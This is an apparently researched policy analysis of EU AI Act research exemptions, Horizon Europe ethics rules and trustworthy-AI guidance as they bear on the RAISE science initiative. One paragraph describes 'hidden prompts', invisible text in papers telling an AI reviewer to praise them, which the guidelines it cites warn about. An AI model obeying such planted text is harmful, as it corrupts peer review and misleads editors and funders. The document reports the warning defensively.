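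A scientist who uses a commercial chatbot gets no exemption, because the company behind it didn't develop it specifically for research. Recital 25 addresses this situation almost directly, leaving little doubt. The consequences are mild, though, because the company is the provider and has most of the duties. The university is a "deployer", an organisation that uses an AI system, and mainly has to take measures to support its staff's AI literacy. The same should hold for the RAISE researchers whom Google is giving access to its general models.

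The physics model that CERN plans with Mistral could end up outside both exemptions if Mistral later wants to sell it. Article 2(8) covers the partners while they are building the model, even if they hope to sell it. Once physicists use it to analyse real collisions, it is in service, and only Article 2(6) can exempt it. A plan to sell the same model would then undermine the claim that its sole purpose is scientific. The partners could reduce this risk by keeping a research version separate from any commercial one. Losing both exemptions would do more harm to a similar partnership in medicine, because a model that identifies particles is very unlikely to be high-risk.

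### Too narrow or too easy to abuse?

Wernick and Meding of the University of Tübingen argue that the exemptions don't fit how AI researchers work. Researchers routinely publish code and models alongside their papers, and major conferences encourage this. Even a demo on a website can turn a model into an AI system that the act regulates. They fear that researchers who lack the time, money and expertise to comply will publish less.

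They consider three objections. The first is that freedom of science is a fundamental right in the EU, and they reply that the act protects science through specific exemptions, which don't cover publication. The second is that academic publishing isn't a commercial activity, and they reply that "commercial" extends to professional contexts. The third is that the act is a product-safety law and research doesn't make products, and they reply that the act also protects fundamental rights. The second reply seems the weakest. Most academic work is professional without being commercial, and under the Blue Guide, whether an activity is commercial depends on the circumstances of each supply rather than on whether the supplier is a professional. But a researcher can't be certain that a regulator would agree, and that uncertainty may be enough to discourage publication.

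Research on banned practices is probably exempt if the AI is purely scientific, because Article 2(6) exempts such AI from the whole regulation. Article 2(12), on open-source systems, expressly keeps the bans in place, which suggests that lawmakers would have done the same in Article 2(6) if they had wanted to. Wernick and Meding disagree, arguing that the exemptions don't cover banned practices, so that even in-house research on them could be illegal.

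They advise researchers to publish only the model, not a complete system, because the high-risk duties apply to systems. They also advise stating that the model is for scientific research only and making users agree to this. This is sensible for a medical model, but a licence that limits use to research isn't open source in the usual sense, so researchers who follow the advice may lose the open-source exemption. Such a licence would also stop startups from building on the model, which is one of the uses RAISE is meant to support.

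Other scholars worry more that companies will abuse the exemption. Colonna asked in the title of a 2023 paper, written before the act was final, whether the act's research exemption was "a mechanism for regulatory arbitrage", meaning a way to avoid rules by labelling product development as research. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article on HealthManagement.org, describes the boundaries between laboratory and real-world testing, and between scientific and commercial aims, as often blurred and open to misuse. For example, a company could give a university a nearly finished diagnostic tool, call its use in a hospital a scientific study and collect evidence for years without following the high-risk rules.

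The company would still have to comply once it sold the tool, so the exemption can only delay the rules. But that delay matters for the patients in the study. Wernick and Meding, who also recognise this danger, want a clear freedom to publish, with a label for research models that don't yet comply and safeguards to stop companies from using publication as a loophole. That seems better than stretching the meaning of "scientific".

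Both worries apply to only some of the disciplines in RAISE. Three of SCIANCE's five pilot areas (physics and astronomy, materials science, and earth sciences) will rarely produce anything high-risk. Life science will produce high-risk systems whenever a model helps to diagnose or treat patients. The social sciences may too, since a model that predicts which students will fail could be covered by the rules for education if a school used it.

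### When a lab uses its own models

RAISE's frontier AI labs may use their own models for their daily work without ever releasing them. The act's definition of putting into service includes supply "for own use", so Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, concludes that the act arguably covers such internal use unless the model or system is purely scientific.

The act's duties for general-purpose models start only when a provider places them on the market. Under Recital 97, those duties don't apply to a developer's own model if it serves purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But under the same recital, a model also counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Pistillo expects this rule to cover most internal use, since a model usually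 needs tools and access to other software before it can do much.

A frontier lab would therefore often depend on Article 2(6), and on where the line falls between scientific and product-oriented research. To find that line, Pistillo looks to REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research develops a product or scales up its production. By analogy, training a small model to study how AI systems fail or how they work internally would be scientific, while using a model to help build a more capable successor would be product-oriented.

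This reading would be awkward for RAISE, because building more capable models is part of its "Science for AI" aim. Pistillo, crediting Finck (2025), draws a more generous comparison with the EU's data-protection law, whose preamble counts technological development, applied research and privately funded research as scientific. REACH is closer in structure to the AI Act, since it separates the same two kinds of research as Recital 25. However, it seems wrong to treat all work on capabilities as product development when a university lab has no product. A company in the same network that does have a product would find it harder to claim the exemption for the same experiment.

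### Missing guidance and new dates

The European Commission planned to carry out its promised assessment of the research exemption for spin-offs in the last quarter of 2025, as part of an analysis of what the AI Act means for scientists. As of December 2026, it doesn't appear to have published this analysis.

The European Commission later made a broader promise in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. It acknowledged requests for clearer guidance on both exemptions, especially for pre-clinical research and the development of medicines and medical devices, and promised to prioritise it. This guidance doesn't seem to have appeared either, although other items from the same plan have. The Commission consulted on draft guidelines for classifying high-risk systems from 19 May to 23 June 2026, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification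 of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). It has also issued guidelines on transparency, according to CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements*.

Lawmakers could have settled the matter in the Digital Omnibus, officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The amendment changed other parts of Article 2 but left both research exemptions as they were. It also extended several concessions for small companies to somewhat larger ones, but it did not give public research institutions the same treatment as small companies, which Wernick and Meding had asked for.

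The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses in Annex III, 16 months later than originally planned, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, 12 months later. The European Parliament and Council justified the delay on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were late. Many RAISE pilot projects will probably still be running when the rules start to apply, so a medical team that begins in 2027 should plan for them. It's unclear how far the act's conditions for real-world testing bind a medical trial before August 2028, because the rules that classify the device as high-risk don't apply until then.

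Spin-offs also benefit from selling early under the new dates. A company that lawfully places a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can usually keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Regulatory sandboxes are also late. A sandbox lets a developer build and test a system before it reaches the market, for a limited time and under a plan agreed with the authorities. The plan can include tests in real-world conditions. Every EU country must have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027, and the Commission wants scientists to help design and run them. A materials startup may not need one, since the act probably places few requirements on its model. A diagnostics spin-off would benefit more. The amendment allows the Commission's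 AI Office to open a sandbox for the whole EU, mainly for systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, but it generally won't cover AI in medical devices, so the spin-off will generally have to rely on a national one.

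## How trustworthy-AI goals apply to RAISE research

The AI Act exempts much of RAISE's research and places few duties on most of the rest, so the trustworthiness of that research depends mainly on the contract scientists sign when they accept a Horizon Europe grant. The EU also offers guidance, expert advice and plans for evaluating models, but most of these do not bind researchers.

### What "trustworthy" means

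The term comes from guidelines that a group of experts appointed by the Commission published in 2019. Trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust, which the group spelled out in seven requirements:

- **Human agency and oversight:** people can supervise the system and overrule it.
- **Technical robustness and safety:** it is accurate, resists attacks and fails safely.
- **Privacy and data governance:** it protects personal data and uses data of good quality.
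- **Transparency:** people can trace and understand its results, and know they are dealing with AI.
- **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness:** it avoids unfair bias and is accessible.
- **Societal and environmental well-being:** it benefits society and limits environmental damage.
- **Accountability:** someone answers for the system, and auditors can examine it.

AI safety in the narrower sense means preventing very serious harm from capable AI. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, warned that science can't currently guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Only the robustness and safety requirement deals directly with such harm, because a model could meet standards for fairness, documentation and data protection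 and still help someone design a pathogen.

Research integrity concerns how scientists behave, so a researcher who fabricates data violates it even without using AI. In the AI in Science Strategy, the European Commission largely treats the three ideas as one. It promises AI that is explainable, safe and aligned with human rights, and expects this AI to preserve the credibility of science.

### What binds researchers

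| Instrument | Who applies it | When | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Europe ethics appraisal | Applicants, then the Commission and independent experts | Before the grant, with possible checks later | Yes |
| Ethics by design | The research team | From the design stage onwards | Partly |
| Living guidelines on generative AI | Researchers, their organisations and funders | Whenever they use generative AI | No |
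| Ethics group's opinion | The Commission, as advice | Not yet published | No |
| Evaluation hub | The Commission's Joint Research Centre | Due in 2027 | No |
| RAISE working group | Appointed experts | While RAISE sets its research agenda | No |

According to the University of Trento (2025), the ethics appraisal rests on Article 19 of the Horizon Europe regulation and Article 14 of the standard grant agreement. Applicants fill in a table of ethics issues, in which AI has its own category, and describe how they will handle each issue they tick. The Commission and independent experts then screen the whole proposal. According to the University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026), "serious or complex" issues, such as potential misuse, lead to a fuller assessment before the grant agreement is signed. Any resulting conditions become obligations in that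 agreement. A project that still fails after a second assessment receives no funding.

Karatzas (2022), in a presentation on the programme's ethics rules, listed due diligence on the trustworthiness of all AI that projects use or develop. This duty applies even to a chemist who only runs someone else's model. The European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) explains that this is because the way people use an AI system can change its ethical characteristics. The duty does not depend on the AI Act, so a project exempt from the act must still pass the appraisal.

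Under "ethics by design", a team builds ethical requirements into an AI system from the start. It is less clear how binding this approach is. The European Commission's *Guidance note — Potential misuse of research* (2021) states that AI projects "must" adopt it, but adds that this will make compliance easier, which sounds more like advice. However, a standard clause in the ethics reports requires grant holders to follow the self-assessment guide, which calls for an ethical approach from design to use.

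An older version of that guide, which the European Society of Endocrinology reproduces, also encouraged teams to use a checklist for trustworthy AI, but only until the AI Act entered into force. That time limit made sense for products, but the rules meant to replace the checklist never apply to exempt research.

### Guidance, advice and evaluation

The living guidelines help scientists use generative AI responsibly. They draw on both the 2019 guidelines and the European code of conduct for research integrity, according to SwissCore's *New guidelines on the use of AI in research*, but most of their core principles are about integrity. Under the latest version, the European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026), researchers remain accountable for what AI produces and should protect confidential material, disclose their use of AI and consider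 whether AI is the right tool.

The guidelines date from 2024 and are now in their fourth version. The third, from May 2026, warned organisations about "hidden prompts", according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Updated ERA living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI*. These are instructions to an AI system that are hidden from people, such as invisible text in a paper that tells an AI reviewer to praise it. The fourth, from October, added guidance on agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks with some autonomy. It also expanded the advice on using AI to review papers and funding proposals, as the Commission announced in *ERA Living Guidelines on the responsible use of Generative AI in research* (2026). The guidelines will probably be less useful to scientists who build their own models.

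The Commission also said it would ask the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, its independent ethics advisers, for an opinion on AI in science. The group does not seem to have published one by December 2026, and its list of forthcoming advice covers only two topics: science and democracy, and ultra-processed foods. On 16 November 2026, the group and the Commission's chief scientific advisers published a joint statement on AI in general, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They would let lower-risk applications move faster, but want stronger testing and human oversight for uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it.

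The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house research service, could provide some of that independent evaluation. The Commission plans in the strategy to set up a hub there to evaluate AI models in strategic scientific fields. A footnote on these "scientific AI models" refers to the AI Act's scientific-use exemption, so the hub seems intended for models that the Act exempts. The Commission is tentative about the details, writing that the JRC's work "may include" assessing the models and "possibly" developing European measures of their trustworthiness.

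The hub is due in 2027, but the Joint Research Centre's *Scientific AI Hub* was already online by June 2026. The Centre describes it as continuously monitoring and evaluating scientific models, and it also brings together research, tools and event information. It's unclear whether this is the promised hub or mainly a website for it. Evaluation is also difficult, and the Centre has published a paper on nine challenges in AI benchmarking.

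RAISE has a working group of 15 experts on trustworthy AI. According to RAISE's *Open Science & Trustworthy AI*, they are considering how to build trustworthy AI into research, how legal and ethical frameworks should change, and how to maintain public trust. Their conclusions feed into the research agenda that SCIANCE is writing, so the group can influence what RAISE funds later, but it can't approve or stop a project.

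### A biological model, from proposal to release

Suppose a RAISE life-science network wants to train a foundation model on the genomes of many organisms, including viruses, and then publish it. The model might help scientists design vaccines, but it might also help someone make a virus more dangerous. Research with both peaceful and harmful uses is called "dual-use".

The European Commission acknowledges in the strategy that biological models can generate new biological agents from scratch, and that the risk of misuse requires "special mitigation measures". It refers developers of general-purpose models to the AI Act and its code of practice for guidance. That probably doesn't help this network, because a specialised biological model is unlikely to count as general-purpose.

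The ethics appraisal is the most likely to catch the problem. The Commission's misuse guidance includes a similar example, a lab that reconstructs an extinct virus. Applicants must use a separate security table to declare research that could lead to biological weapons. The Commission may then add conditions to the grant, such as requiring the network to leave dangerous viruses out of the training data, restrict access to the model or appoint a security advisory board.

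But the reviewers judge a plan, and nobody can be sure what a foundation model can do until after training. The network would have to report any substantial new ethics issue, but noticing one may require tests that the reviewers never asked for. A team that breaks its obligations can lose some or all of its grant. The threat of losing money is much weaker once the project has ended, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

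Ethics by design would do less to stop an attacker who downloads the model and strips out its safeguards than to address other weaknesses, such as poor protection of the human genomes in the training data. The living guidelines would matter if someone on the team let an AI agent analyse the results, but would probably have little influence on whether to publish the model. The advisers' joint statement is more relevant to that decision, since publication is about as hard to reverse as a deployment can be. However, the statement is advice to policy makers and doesn't bind the network.

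The evaluation hub could fill the gap by testing the model before release, but so far the Commission hasn't said that RAISE networks must submit their models or wait for the results. The working group might even encourage open release, since one of its main aims is to make science more open. Its published scope includes explainability, data protection and intellectual property but doesn't mention misuse. Openness is good for most models but could be dangerous for this one.

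The weakest point is therefore the period between the grant decision and publication. The Commission could close much of this gap by making tests for dangerous capabilities before release a condition of every grant for a biological foundation model. It can already impose this condition on individual projects.

### Is trust a competitive advantage?

The Commission counts trustworthy AI among Europe's "unique strengths" and calls it a strategic opportunity. The idea is that distrust holds back the use of AI in science, so whoever offers AI that people trust will gain users.

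The strategy's evidence comes mostly from surveys. In a Eurobarometer poll, only 38% of Europeans trusted scientific discoveries made with AI. In a survey by Wiley, a scientific publisher, 81% of researchers had concerns about AI models, and 63% cited a lack of guidelines.

These figures show that unease is common, but not that European rules would reduce it or that scientists would choose a more trustworthy model over a more capable one. The 81% also combines concerns about ethics, accuracy, privacy and security, and transparency, so it includes researchers who only want fewer errors. Scientists' behaviour may be better evidence than their survey answers, and they have adopted AlphaFold in large numbers. AlphaFold does give a confidence score for each part of a predicted structure, which is a kind of trustworthiness, but providing that score didn't require a European strategy.

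The 63% figure is probably the most useful one for the Commission, because guidelines are easy to provide. If researchers still say they lack guidelines when the Commission's are in their fourth version, many may not know about them.

Trust is probably worth more in some markets than in others. A hospital buying a diagnostic tool needs evidence that the tool is safe, and a spin-off that kept good records during its research will find it easier to meet the AI Act's high-risk rules. A battery maker mainly wants to know whether the predicted compound works. Foreign companies can also meet European standards when the market is worth it, so any advantage for European companies may not last.

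Checks also take time, and critics already complain that RAISE is slow. The Commission can reasonably respond by citing a JRC report on AI in science. According to SwissCore's summary, *Role of AI in the scientific research method*, false information from AI can go undetected when human oversight weakens, and Europe needs safeguards if AI is to improve the quality of science as well as its speed. A lab that acts on a false prediction can lose weeks. The ethics screening, which takes place during or shortly after the scientific evaluation, should also cause little delay for low-risk projects.

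This answer is convincing for accuracy, where the checks help the project itself, but less so for misuse. Testing whether a biological model could help build a weapon doesn't improve the model's predictions, so the network pays for tests that mostly benefit others. A network in a hurry has little reason to run them voluntarily, so the Commission should probably pay for them.

### Safety research and another kind of "CERN for AI"

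The Commission wants RAISE to support AI "beyond the current state of the art", which makes safety research more important. Yet none of the four pilot calls reported in the press is specifically for safety research, and the strategy's list of pilot actions doesn't mention it. Applicants could include safety work in a broader proposal, but it would compete with work on more capable models for the same money. Outside the pilot, the Commission has committed another €70 million to large multimodal models, which handle several types of data, to go beyond current capabilities.

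This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's position on frontier AI elsewhere. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Commission joined the leaders of 21 countries in calling for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. University labs with access to public supercomputers are obvious candidates to develop those tests.

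RAISE's design largely follows a proposal in *Successful and timely uptake of Artificial Intelligence in science in the EU* (2024), by the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors. The advisers proposed a European Distributed Institute for AI in Science (EDIRAS). According to European Interest, they wanted it to ensure robust and ethical AI in line with values such as fairness and transparency, and they preferred a distributed institute to a central one.

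The Centre for Future Generations has argued for something closer to the original "CERN for AI", a central institution with its own staff and computing power to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI. Centralisation benefits safety, since a single institution can protect its models against theft, test them before release and withhold dangerous ones. This would be difficult for RAISE, because its researchers work for many organisations with different levels of security.

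A central lab would be very expensive, and if it tried to match the best American and Chinese models, it would face the same pressure to cut corners as their developers. Much safety research doesn't need such a lab. Academic groups can use the AI Factories to study how openly available models fail, or to develop tests for dangerous biological capabilities. A RAISE call of about €30 million, the amount reported for doctoral training, would pay for a good deal of this work.
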